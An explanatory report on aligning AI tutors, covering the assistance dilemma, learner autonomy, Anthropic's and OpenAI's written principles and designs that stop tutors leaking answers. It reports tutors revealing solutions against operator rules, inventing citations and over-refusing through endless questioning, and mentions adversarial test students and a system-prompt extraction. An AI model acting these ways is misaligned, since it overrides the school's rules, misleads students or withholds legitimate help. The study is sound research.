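# Value Alignment of AI Tutors: Learner Autonomy, Accuracy and Over-Dependence

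## AI tutors and three things expected of them

An AI tutor is a language model (a program that writes replies in ordinary language) configured to help someone learn a subject through conversation. Aligning it with the right values means making its behaviour serve the student's learning, which can differ from doing what the student asks in the moment.

A student has to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. She writes 3x − 4 = 2x + 5, gets x = 9, sees 17 in the answer key and tells the tutor that she is stuck. The tutor could send a full solution, which expands the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, then subtracts 2x and adds 12 to get x = 17. Or it could give a hint by asking her to put 9 back into the original equation, compare the two sides (15 and 23) and look again at what the 3 multiplies.

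The full solution is correct, quick and what she wanted, and it would be the better reply if she only needed to finish the homework. But on Friday she will have to solve 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4 in a test without help, and a student who has only watched a bracket being expanded may well make the same mistake and write 5x − 2. The hint takes her a few minutes and causes some irritation, but it lets her find the mistake herself. It can also fail, because if she doesn't know what a number in front of a bracket means, seeing 15 and 23 won't help her.

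### From hand-written hints to written instructions

Tutoring software is decades older than today's language models. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), people had to write all the teaching rules, subject knowledge and feedback rules for the early systems by hand. For the bracket problem, someone had to foresee the line 3x − 4 and prepare hints for it, usually a series that ran from a general nudge to the answer itself. This was slow and expensive, but it meant that someone could check each hint before any student saw it.

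A developer, company or school can turn a language model into a fluent tutor with one system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the student writes anything. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) studied a university chemistry tutor of this kind, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its prompt told the model never to solve the problem, to ask one question at a time, to keep replies to three sentences and to give more specific hints after each wrong answer. It also contained four prepared questions with their correct answers. The model composed everything else afresh for each student, so it could respond to unforeseen errors, but nobody had checked its wording beforehand.

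A guided tutor is an AI tutor instructed or trained to give hints and questions before, or instead of, full answers. An open chatbot is a general assistant that has no teaching rules and gives the answer when asked. The same underlying model can be used as either.

### The assistance dilemma

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on hand-built tutors for school mathematics, coined the term "assistance dilemma" in 2007 for the problem of deciding how much a tutor should help. Giving information saves time and keeps the student accurate, but too much of it removes the practice she came for, which is producing the solution herself and recalling what she already knows. If the tutor gives too little help, she gets stuck.

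The effort of getting help also matters. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), a paper on tutors for mathematical reasoning, draws on Aleven's work to argue that students overuse answers when help is too easy to get and give up on repairing their mistakes when it is too hard to get.

Teachers have long disagreed about this, some favouring direct instruction and others discovery. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, an encyclopedia entry from a learning-science research centre, argues that the best amount of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows, so neither approach will turn out to be right in every case. Researchers have to find the best amount by experiment.

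It also helps to stop thinking of help as a switch. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, built a programming tutor around a ladder with eight rungs:

1. encouragement
2. a restatement of the problem
3. a pointer to the relevant concept
4. a leading question about the next step
5. a description of the method in words
6. a worked example on a different problem
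7. an outline of the solution with the key lines blank
8. the full solution

The algebra hint is at about the fourth rung. A student who has never understood brackets probably needs the sixth, and Pisan's software allows more help for students with weaker mastery.

A student who stays stuck needs more than the same level of help repeated. Ahtisham and colleagues analysed 1,260 real sessions with the chemistry tutor and found that the odds of recovery on the next turn fell by 12.7% with each further turn without a fully correct reply. After a prepared question had failed, recovery followed in 28.1% of cases when the tutor asked it again and in 39.8% when the tutor addressed the student's error. The study did not assign the tutor's moves at random, so the students who received error feedback may already have been nearer the answer. A correct next reply also does not establish lasting learning.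 Still, the pattern counts against having a guided tutor keep asking questions whatever happens.

### Learner autonomy

Learner autonomy is the learner's capacity and freedom to set goals, choose when to seek help and judge their own work. A student may be free to choose now but unable to act alone later, and two psychological theories help to distinguish freedom from capacity.

In self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, autonomy is a sense of initiative and ownership in one's actions (Ryan and Deci, 2020, *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*). Choice often supports that feeling, but choosing between options she does not want does nothing for a student's sense of autonomy, and a student with no options can still feel autonomous if she accepts the point of the task. Ryan and Deci also review a study of human teachers in which giving hints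 to stuck students was associated with more autonomous motivation, while telling students answers and issuing directives was associated with less. The evidence is correlational and concerns people, so applying it to software is only a hypothesis. It does suggest that a tutor can give a hint without imposing on the student. A flat refusal might be an imposition, and Ryan and Deci advise teachers who require something to give a meaningful reason for it.

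The other theory, self-regulated learning, is about what learners do. Zimmerman (2002), in *Becoming a Self-Regulated Learner*, divides the process into three repeating phases. In forethought, the student sets a goal, such as learning to expand brackets by Friday, and plans how to reach it. During performance, she applies a method and monitors her progress. In self-reflection, she judges the result and decides what caused it. "I multiplied only the first term" is a more useful explanation than "I am bad at maths" because it gives her something to change. When a tutor gives her the full solution, she no longer has to do most of this monitoring and judging herself.

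Zimmerman counts asking for help among the skills of a self-regulated learner, so autonomy cannot mean never asking. But in 2002 he also warned that if teachers could help every student with every difficulty throughout the school day, their help might undermine students' ability to regulate their own learning. This was hypothetical at the time, but a tutor on a phone can now offer nearly that much help.

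*AIED's Unfinished Mission* (Lane, 2026), an essay for researchers on AI in education, draws on the psychologist Garvin Brod's distinction between having choices about AI and being able to make good learning decisions and carry them out. More freedom does not always improve that ability. Lane cites an experiment with a learning game in which students with moderate control learned more than those with none or a great deal.

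A tutor that withholds an answer a student has asked for limits her freedom now in the hope of making her more capable later. This is easier to defend for a thirteen-year-old practising algebra than for an adult who has already decided which parts of a subject to learn and wants one step checked.

### Accuracy

A tutor has to be right about the subject, right about the student, and candid when it cannot tell.

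A few lines of code can confirm that x = 17 by substitution, since both sides of the equation come to 39, but software can't check a history essay this way. Pisan argues that something other than the model should judge correctness wherever possible. In his design, conventional software compiles and tests the student's program and the model only explains the result, because language models state falsehoods with confidence and, when they comment on code, "correct" lines that were already right and miss real bugs.

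Diagnosing a student's mistake is separate from knowing the right answer. Suppose the tutor knows that the answer is 17 but wrongly tells the student that she mishandled the 2x. Every equation in its reply may be true, but she will look for her mistake in the wrong line. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), a paper on training AI tutors, describes a tutor that knows the content but not the student's state, and whose every move has to help discover that state and also change it.

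Sometimes a tutor cannot tell from the work why a student made a mistake. The student may have written 3x − 4 because she believes the 3 multiplies only the first term, or because she lost the bracket when copying. A lesson on brackets would help in the first case but waste her time in the second. Honest uncertainty means that the tutor's stated confidence matches its evidence, so here it would ask how she got from one line to the next before naming a cause. Hedging every sentence would fail the same standard, because the student could not tell which claims were doubtful.

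### Healthy reliance and over-dependence

People rely on teachers, textbooks and calculators, and mostly learn more by doing so. Reliance on an AI tutor becomes over-dependence when it leaves the learner less able, or less willing, to work without it. Her ability is best judged against what it would have been had she spent the same time studying without the tutor. By this measure, a learner can be over-dependent without losing any skill she had, if she fails to build one that ordinary practice would have built.

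Hours of use are a poor measure of over-dependence. A student who consults the tutor every evening to check finished work may be relying on it in a healthier way than one who uses it twice a week to copy solutions. A student can also be able to work without the tutor but unwilling to try, such as one who could solve an equation but gives up when she finds the tutor unavailable.

Handing mental work to a tool is called cognitive offloading. *Reclaiming Epistemic Agency* (2026), a framework for the use of generative AI in education, cites research in which offloading was associated with deeper learning only when students did it deliberately rather than out of habit. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) worry most about students offloading planning, checking and evaluating, because those students get no practice in finding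 out what they do not know.

### Aided performance, the unaided test and effect sizes

Aided performance is how well students do while they can use the tutor. It is easy to record, but it is also easy to mistake for learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) uses "performance" for what students do during practice and "learning" only for what shows up in long-term retention or in transfer to new tasks. Soderstrom and Bjork found that some changes to practice raise one and lower the other. They also found that people often take their own success in practice as a sign that they have learned, so asking students how much they learned does not solve the problem.

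An unaided test is one the student takes without AI, to see what she has learned. Its timing and content affect what it measures. If she solves 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4 ten minutes after the session, she may still have the hint in mind. If she solves it three weeks later, she has retained the method, and if she can set up and solve a word problem that needs a bracket, she has transferred it.

Because tests use different scales, researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

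effect size = (average score with the tutor − average score without it) ÷ SD

If the tutor group averages 66 points, the comparison group averages 60, and the standard deviation (SD) is 12, the effect is 0.5 SD. If scores are normally distributed, the average student in the tutor group scores at the 69th percentile of the comparison group. The effect size depends on the spread of scores as well as the gain, so the same six points in a selective class with an SD of 8 would be an effect of 0.75 SD. Many reviews report Hedges' g, which is the same measure with a slight correction for small samples.

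A large effect size also doesn't show what kind of test produced it. Yan and colleagues discuss a review of 69 studies that estimated the effect of ChatGPT and similar tools on academic performance at g = 0.7, which would be a remarkable result for any teaching method. They think this figure probably reflects success on the immediate task rather than learning.

### Principle-based alignment

Principle-based alignment shapes a model's behaviour with a written set of principles, such as "Do not reveal the solution before the student has made an attempt". A developer can put the principles in the system prompt, train the model to follow them, or have a second model grade replies against them. A set of principles used in training to criticise, revise and rank replies is called a constitution. Pisan keeps the teaching rules outside the model, where an instructor can inspect and change them without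 retraining, but he does not trust a prompt to keep the tutor following them when a frustrated student pushes. Answer leakage occurs when a tutor reveals the solution before its principles allow it. Even if a tutor always followed its principles, students might not learn more, because the principles specify only the tutor's behaviour and the benefit to students is an assumption.

### Which evidence answers which question

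Principle documents describe how developers intend a tutor to behave. Training experiments and model tests check whether it does. They often use a simulated student (a language model that plays a learner) and an LLM judge (a language model that grades replies against a rubric). These methods are good for catching tutors that give away answers or advise students poorly, but they cannot establish that people learn. Error studies compare a tutor's statements and diagnoses with ones that experts have verified. Finding out whether students notice the mistakes requires a further study with students.

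The strongest evidence on learning and over-dependence comes from controlled experiments that randomly assign students to a tutor or a comparison group, then give everyone an unaided test. Classroom trials test whether the effect holds in ordinary teaching. Many are cluster-randomised, assigning whole classes or schools, partly so that students with the tutor don't share it with classmates in the comparison group. Usage records show what students do when no researcher has told them how to use the tool, though a link between asking for answers and low marks may only mean that struggling students ask more. Surveys are well suited to measuring feelings of autonomy, such as ownership of the work, but they measure learning poorly.

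Of the 88 studies of AI tutoring that Adak and colleagues examined, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 reported any later outcome for the learner or the task.

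## Written principles for AI tutors

An AI tutor usually works under two sets of written principles. The company that trained the underlying model wrote one to cover everything from coding to recipes, and whoever set up the tutor wrote the other, often as a system prompt of a page or less. The two can conflict over how the tutor should respond when a student asks for an answer.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

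Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its current constitution in January 2026. None of its main sections is about teaching, and the most relevant passage for a tutor is about reliance. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith accept the kinds of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. They treat the case differently if the person "has expressed a desire to improve their own abilities", or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in the person's interest.

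An adult who signs up for a programming course has expressed a desire to learn, but a thirteen-year-old in a compulsory algebra class may not have, though her school has done so for her. For most pupils, Claude must therefore rely largely on inference, and two careful readers could infer different things from the same message.

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview", and also to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing. A pupil can decide how to spend her evening but not whether her coursework has to be her own, and homework falls partly within her purview. Askell and Carlsmith worry about Claude being too protective as well as too compliant. The failures they list include unrequested lectures, condescension about people's ability to make their own decisions, and a "watered-down version of the task" that comes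 without an explanation. A guided tutor makes the last of these mistakes if it answers a request for a solution with a hint and carries on as though the student had asked for a hint. Claude may decline part of a task without giving its reasons, but it has to be open about declining.

Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than many teachers hold themselves to. Claude should not tell even white lies, so a tutor built on Claude should not call a muddled proof "great work" to encourage a student, or pretend not to know the answer to get her to say more. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to keep its opinions to itself as long as it does not deceive anyone, and by the same logic a tutor can withhold a solution without being dishonest.

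They also explain why they mostly prefer judgement to rules. If a company trains a model to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that does the person no good, the model may come to care more about covering itself than about the person. "Never give the answer" looks like the same type of rule, although they don't discuss it. They grant that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to argue a model out of. A school has good reason to want these advantages if its pupils will push the tutor for answers every evening.

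The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access Claude models. Anthropic also has specialised models that do not fully fit it. The constitution sets out what Anthropic intends for Claude and places no duties on a school that builds a tutor with Claude.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI organised the new version around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.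 That is close to both senses of learner autonomy, freedom and capacity.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to a student who wants an answer. OpenAI wants the model to consider how she might respond to "overlooked consequences, or an opportunity to think more deliberately". For instance, she might recognise that a choice which seems harder now serves her deeper commitments better. The model can raise this with her, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made", because acting on its private view of what someone really wants risks paternalism.

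Anthropic and OpenAI both appeal to what a person would want on reflection. Anthropic uses this idea to distinguish good reliance from bad and leaves that judgment to Claude, while OpenAI is more worried about a model acting on its own guess about what the person would want. Anthropic's wording therefore gives a tutor somewhat more room to conclude that a student would rather learn than be told the answer. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, sees a similar contrast across the two documents as a whole, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic on character. He also complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of OpenAI's new examples, so the examples do little to teach a model how to handle hard cases.

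OpenAI runs a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), the company automatically moves users into it if its system estimates that they are under 18 or they give an age between 13 and 17. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, reports that its homework support is meant to help students learn and not just to produce answers and essays. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the aim as treating "teens like teens", without talking down to them or exposing them to unsuitable material. This aim is open to interpretation, since a sixteen-year-old may well feel talked down to when the chatbot asks a fourth question in a row.

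Neither company claims that its models always follow its written principles. In *Claude’s new constitution*, which announced the January document, Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs might not always live up to that document. According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), OpenAI said that current models do not yet fully reflect its October revision and that it is looking for training methods that would help.

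*SpecEval* (2025) tested an earlier generation of models, 16 in all from six developers, against more than 100 statements from the developers' own published specifications, using prompts written for each statement. A model from the same developer judged each reply, which made the test lenient, but it still found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. In one failure, GPT-4.1 broke OpenAI's principle that a model should be "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees. That fault would matter in a tutor talking to a student who is nervous about an exam.

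### Principles written for education

Google has written five principles specifically for teaching, drawn from learning science, for LearnLM, a family of models it began tuning for education in 2024: inspire active learning, manage cognitive load, adapt to the learner, stimulate curiosity and deepen metacognition (learners' awareness of their own thinking). These are design aims for Google's own models and don't bind other developers. The principles can also conflict, so someone still has to decide which takes priority for a given student. For example, active learning is a reason to ask the student for the next step, while managing cognitive load, the demand a task makes on working memory, is often a reason to show a beginner a complete worked example.

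The UK Department for Education's product safety standards for generative AI are addressed mainly to companies that supply AI products to schools and colleges. In January 2026 the department added a section on cognitive development. The department is concerned that pupils may let AI products do their thinking for them, and it wants suppliers to design products that don't give finished answers by default. The standards are guidance, not a statute, but they are more useful to a head teacher than a model developer's constitution, because she can ask a supplier to show how its product meets them and buy a different product if it doesn't.

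### Who overrules whom

At least six parties have some claim to decide how an AI tutor handles a request: the company that trained the model, the firm that built the tutor, the school, the teacher, the parent and the student. OpenAI resolves conflicts among instructions with what it calls a chain of command. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

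Each principle in the Spec also has a level. Root-level principles come only from the Spec, and neither developers nor users can override them. User-level principles are defaults that a user can override by explicit instruction. Guidelines are weaker defaults that context alone can override. Mowshowitz found this structure essentially unchanged in October 2026.

OpenAI has used tutoring to illustrate the chain of command since the first version of its Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec*, from 2024, includes an example in which a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade algebra student (aged about 14 or 15) and restricts what it may tell her. OpenAI wrote that the developer's instructions should take precedence when they conflict with the user's. So if a school's system prompt forbids full solutions, a student cannot lift the ban by asking, even repeatedly.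 If no one has written such a rule, the model will normally follow her request for the solution, because it is the most specific instruction the model has.

Anthropic has a comparable arrangement for "operators", its term for those who build on its models. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect an operator's reasonable product decisions without asking for a justification, so a school that tells a Claude-based tutor to give only hints need not explain why.

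Teachers and parents have no rank of their own in either scheme. A teacher's wishes count if the school puts them in the system prompt or the tutor has a settings page for staff. If a student pastes her teacher's note into the chat, the note is treated as part of her message and cannot override the school's instructions. Parents depend on whatever controls the product offers, such as those in ChatGPT for Teens.

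OpenAI's protections for users do not always extend to a school's product. Its *Model Spec* (2025) encouraged developers and the administrators of organisations' accounts to follow certain principles the company had adopted for ChatGPT, but did not require them to.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI gives a reason for ranking instructions by their source. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a sensible worry for a company with users in most countries. But the ranking only determines which instruction the model follows, not whether that instruction is good. If a school writes "never reveal an answer under any circumstances", the tutor will try to obey, even with a student who has been stuck for half an hour.

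### Twenty-five principles for teaching teenagers

In 2024, a small project for an introductory course on AI alignment tried to write a constitution for education from the start. Its makers drew on guidance from the US and UK education departments, UNESCO and the EU, and on theories of learning, including self-determination theory, cognitive load theory and situated learning (the theory that people learn best in settings like those where they will use the knowledge). They extracted desirable traits from these sources and wrote them as instructions of the form "choose the response which...", the pattern Anthropic had used for its first constitution. They then reworded the instructions until language models seemed to understand them.

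The result was a list of 25 principles. A tutor should match its replies to adolescent cognitive development, promote critical thinking, support intrinsic motivation, teach students to plan and monitor their own learning, and encourage self-directed learning through guided exploration. It should also encourage collaboration, creativity, cultural competence, ethical reasoning, digital literacy and links between subjects.

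Few teachers would object to much of this list, which is part of the problem. It names only one of the three outcomes, autonomy. No principle requires the tutor to be right about the subject or to admit when it is unsure. None mentions dependence on the tutor or covers what to do when a student asks for the answer.

The makers had planned to train a model on the principles but lacked the expertise and resources, so they pasted all 25 into a system prompt for Claude and compared its replies with those of Claude without the prompt. Many of the replies were similar, but the prompted ones were longer and fuller, suited a teenager's reading level better, and referred explicitly to the principles. The makers then asked Claude to give each reply one overall grade, using a rubric from 1 (not aligned with the principles) to 5 (completely aligned). The average was above 4, and some replies scored as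 high as 4.8. A public test, in which people were to rate replies on each principle separately, had no results when the makers wrote up the project.

A grade above 4 is weak evidence that the prompt worked, because the makers reported no grades for the unprompted replies, which may have scored 4 as well. Claude graded replies written by Claude, using the same text that the replies had quoted, so a reply could gain credit by saying that it promoted critical thinking. A single grade also doesn't show which principles a reply neglected. No student took part, so the grade doesn't measure whether a teenager would have learned more, noticed a mistake or managed without the tutor the next day.

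In a published comment on the project, a reader objected to its principles. One of the 25 is that the tutor should adapt to individual "learning styles", an idea he suspected might be nonsense. He proposed trying versions of the tutor with and without it. The makers had listed reward and punishment among the classic theories of teaching, but he disliked the thought of a machine using them on him, partly because language models make things up and might punish a correct answer. He also doubted that a one-to-one tutor could do much to apply the theory that people learn best in groups.

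More broadly, he argued that applying so many principles at once may rule out good teaching methods. A method that is excellent by most of the theories but poor by one might be rejected, so he suggested separating essential principles from desirable ones. Most of all, he wanted a comparison of what students learn from the tutor with what they learn from a different prompt, a human teacher, a textbook or nothing at all.

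Anthropic's early experience supports the worry about the number of principles. *Claude's Constitution*, a 2023 document that shares its title with the current one, describes a model that drew one principle each time it criticised a reply or compared two. The model never had to satisfy the whole list at once, whereas a system prompt gives it all 25 principles for every reply. Anthropic also found that much longer and more specific principles tended to work less well than broad ones, and that training sometimes made the model judgemental or annoying. It responded by adding principles against preachy and condescending replies. An educational constitution would probably need a few such principles too.

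### Drawing principles from the people affected

The 25 principles came from books and official guidance. Nobody asked teenagers, parents or teachers what they wanted. Researchers have several methods for asking people this, but developed them mostly for general chatbots.

One way to choose written principles is to let people vote on them. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants propose principles and then vote on a selection of them. Another way is to infer principles from people's preferences. In Inverse Constitutional AI, people choose between two replies, and a language model generates principles that might explain their choices.

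*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows why guessing the reason behind a preference is risky. In one example, a user writes a nonsense sentence about having "a flurk in my glooben", and both replies politely ask what this means. An annotator preferred the longer reply because, she wrote, the other had sounded snarky and dismissive. Without her explanation, the obvious guess would be that she likes detail.

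The same ambiguity would arise with a tutor. Suppose a student compares two replies to the bracket problem, a hint and a full solution, and picks the solution. Her choice would support a different principle depending on whether she just wanted to finish, had already tried the hint, or found that only the solution explained the role of the 3.

Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses the reasons people give as well as their choices. It draws on two kinds of material. Contextual principles come from people's reactions to actual replies, and general principles come from what people say they want from AI before they use it. For the contextual material they used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators explain their preferences. For the general material they used written answers from PRISM, a survey that asked people which principles AI should follow. The procedure then has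 four steps:

1. A language model (GPT-4.1 or its smaller version) rewrites each reason or statement as one or more short principles.
2. Software converts each principle into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups principles whose numbers are close.
3. The language model summarises the five most central principles in each group as a single new one.
4. The researchers score the summaries and keep the best. A contextual principle scores well if it predicts people's actual choices, and a general one if it lies near the centre of what people said.

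The method for grouping survey answers also ensures that the result includes the views of sizeable minorities as well as the most common opinion. This would matter in a school, where a minority of pupils might need quite different things from a tutor.

Participants in the evaluation strongly preferred the grounded constitution to one made by Inverse Constitutional AI, both for their own use and for AI in general. Models trained on the two constitutions performed about equally on standard benchmarks, but the one trained on the grounded constitution put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

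The most useful finding for tutoring is that people mostly talked about directness and getting a correct answer at once when they explained their preferences between actual replies. They brought up fairness, tone and safety much more often when they described in advance what they wanted from AI. If students behave the same way, a company that bases its tutor's principles on ratings of replies will end up with a tutor that gives answers as readily as an open chatbot. Yet the same students might well say at the start of term that they want to pass the exam on their own. A school could collect both kinds of statement, and add those of teachers and parents, who rarely see the replies. It still would not know whether the principles help students learn, because people can agree on a teaching method that doesn't work.

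### The night before the exam

At 10:30 the night before a 9 a.m. maths exam, a 16-year-old is stuck on solving x² − 6x + 4 = 0 by completing the square. She tells the tutor that she wants the full solution and no more questions. The solution is short: since (x − 3)² = x² − 6x + 9, the equation becomes (x − 3)² = 5, so x = 3 ± √5.

Suppose first that the tutor runs on Claude and its system prompt has no instructions about giving solutions. The student wants the solution now, but her final goal is almost certainly a good mark tomorrow, which she has to earn without Claude. That favours teaching her, but it is only a weak reason to withhold the solution, because reading one and then trying a similar problem is an ordinary way to revise, and she could easily endorse it on reflection. The reply that best fits Anthropic's text gives the full solution, explains the step where she got stuck and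 offers a second equation for her to try alone if she wants to.

OpenAI's October text leads to a similar result. The model can point out that the student will have to do this by herself in the morning, then leave the decision to her. In practice, a 16-year-old using ChatGPT should get the teen version, which puts more emphasis on teaching.

Now suppose that her school set up the tutor and forbade full solutions to assigned problems. Under either company's rules of precedence, the school's rule overrides her request. The tutor can still do more than ask her another question. It can tell her plainly that it won't solve this equation, then work through a different one in full. For example, x² − 8x + 3 = 0 becomes (x − 4)² = 13, so x = 4 ± √13. This reply, the sixth rung of Pisan's ladder, follows the school's rule and shows her the whole method. Google's principles would support it as a way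 to manage cognitive load late in the evening. The 25 principles for teenagers would also support it, but they would support almost any reply.

The main reason to withhold the solution is that the student will sit the exam without the tutor. Soderstrom and Bjork's findings suggest that a solution she reads at half past ten may feel like learning but be forgotten by nine. A tired, anxious student is also less reflective, so what she demands at night may differ from what she would have chosen in September. If the tutor gives in whenever someone mentions an exam, students will soon learn to mention one on other evenings too. With a firm rule, the tutor does not have to judge whose emergency is real, which it cannot do from a few lines of text.

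The argument that forced questioning is paternalistic starts with what the student knows and the tutor doesn't: how long she has tried, which topics she has left to revise, and how much sleep she needs. In Zimmerman's account, asking for help is part of regulating one's own learning. A tutor that meets every request with a question teaches her that asking is pointless, and it may not even get her to think. Ahtisham and colleagues' chemistry sessions are evidence against endless questioning, and in trials in ordinary classes, some students ignored a questioning tutor. She can also copy the solution from another chatbot without being taught anything.

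Paternalism is a stronger objection to endless questioning than to withholding answers. None of the companies' principles supports a tutor that keeps questioning a student who has said she is stuck and wants to stop, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's both contain warnings that count against it. Delaying the answer is much easier to defend, provided the student knows about the delay and knows it will end. A school could write into the system prompt that the tutor asks for one attempt, gives one hint, then shows a worked example on a different problem, and finally gives the full solution to anyone who still wants it. The school could explain the rule and the reason for it to students at the start of term, before exams are close.

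## Training a tutor to follow principles

A school can take a few minutes to write a system prompt with a rule for when the tutor should give solutions. A developer can go further by building software that checks each reply before the student sees it, or by training the model until it follows the rule without needing it in the prompt.

### Study modes

OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT on 29 July 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's aims for it: encourage active participation, manage cognitive load, develop metacognition, foster curiosity and give supportive feedback. Google's list for LearnLM is similar. Willison asked ChatGPT for its study-mode instructions in several ways and got the same text each time, so he thinks he has the real prompt.

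At launch, study mode was only a prompt. OpenAI used a prompt because it could revise it quickly as students reacted, and accepted that this would lead to "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked.

Anthropic introduced a learning mode in April 2025 for users of Claude for Education. It opened the mode to everyone that August as an option in Claude's style menu, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. Google's Gemini has a similar mode called Guided Learning.

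Students can switch ChatGPT's study mode on and off during a conversation, according to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025). This suits an adult who knows when she wants to be taught, but it does little for a pupil who just wants the answer, because she can turn the mode off when its principles would start to matter.

A school can lock the prompt, but the model may still not follow it. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to behave like a tutor and found that it gave away the solution in 35.2% of conversations with a simulated student. Pisan blames the number of aims in one prompt, which has to simultaneously make the model warm, Socratic, factually careful and unwilling to reveal answers.

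### A supervisor that checks each reply

Pisan's solution, from August 2026, is to leave the model as it is and surround it with software that enforces the limit on help. A turn in his programming tutor goes roughly like this:

1. Ordinary code looks up the student's record of mastery and sets the highest rung of the help ladder that the reply may reach. This code never reads her message, so she cannot argue the limit upwards.
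2. The language model drafts a reply within that limit.
3. A detector, which is also ordinary code, removes any solution code from the draft.
4. If the turn is risky, a second language model compares the draft with the limit and allows it, sends it back or blocks it. This judge doesn't see the student's message either.

The tutor gets one chance to revise a rejected draft. If the detector still finds solution code, the software sends a stock pointer instead.

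Pisan tuned the system with scripted students. One was honestly stuck, one kept demanding the code, one claimed that a teaching assistant had approved it, and one tried to override the tutor's instructions. In the first run, the judge sent back 43% of the replies to honest students, and only 54% of the replies to difficult ones seemed to stay within the limit. The second figure was too low because the auditing model did not have access to the course materials the tutor cited, so it rejected genuine citations. The true figure was about 77%.

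Pisan had the judge record a reason for each rejection, which helped him find faults he might not have guessed. The limit for confident students was so low that the tutor could not help them debug their own code. The tutor had also invented citations when its search found nothing relevant, because it had been told to base every claim about the course on retrieved material. After he fixed these faults, the tutor kept to the no-code limit but described the exact bug in prose, which gave away the answer just as effectively.

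In the final run, the judge sent back none of the replies to honest students, and every reply to difficult students stayed within the limit. But each run had only about two dozen turns and involved no real students, and Pisan tested the repairs on the same scripted students that had exposed the faults.

He considers needless blocking worse than occasional over-helping, because a student who is refused too often will go back to an ordinary chatbot. The approach also suits programming better than most subjects, because solution code has a recognisable form, although the detector misses solutions written in plain prose or another programming language. Such a detector would not catch a history tutor that supplied a pupil's whole argument.

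### One principle through constitutional training

Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, so the behaviour no longer depends on a prompt. *Institutional AI* describes the constitutional version in two stages, as Anthropic first used it to make a model less harmful. *Institutional AI* (2026) is about AI safety in general, but the same procedure could train a tutor on the principle "prefer the reply that leaves the next step to the student". With the bracket problem from the start, it would go as follows:

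1. The model receives a large set of student messages that tempt it to give answers away. One comes from the student who got x = 9 for 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. The model drafts a full solution.
2. The model reads its draft alongside the principle and writes a critique. The draft expands the bracket, which is the step she got wrong, and leaves her nothing to do.
3. The model rewrites the reply. It now asks her to put 9 back into the equation and look again at what the 3 multiplies.
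4. The developer collects the revised replies and trains a model to produce replies like them directly. This is supervised fine-tuning, or learning by imitation.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each message. A feedback model reads both, along with the principle, and answers a multiple-choice question about which is better. Its confidence in each option becomes a preference label.
6. A preference model learns from the labels to score any reply. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

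The label in step 5 comes from the feedback model's log probabilities. Suppose these are −0.4 for the hint and −1.8 for the full solution, which correspond to probabilities of 0.67 and 0.17. Scaling them to add up to 1 gives a label of 0.80 for the hint and 0.20 for the solution. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) uses a preference model as the reward, as in step 6.

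Nobody appears to have published an AI tutor trained like this on teaching principles. Adak and colleagues reviewed work up to the end of August 2026 and named none. Only 15 of the 88 studies they coded optimised a tutor's behaviour at all. Their discussion of reinforcement learning includes Pisan's supervisor, although Pisan trained no model. A tutor built on Claude inherits the effects of constitutional training, but the constitution is Anthropic's general one.

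The method would probably need changes for teaching. In Anthropic's original version, AI labels replaced human ones only for harmlessness, and people still judged which replies were helpful. Teaching principles change what counts as helpful, so the feedback model would have to recognise good teaching. *MathTutorBench* (2025) gives reason to doubt that it could. General-purpose reward models picked the better of two tutoring replies only slightly more often than chance, and language models with detailed teaching guidelines in their prompts were right less than 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs derived from human annotators' scores reached 80% accuracy.

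The example principle would also reward endless questioning, so the constitution would need another principle about when to stop.

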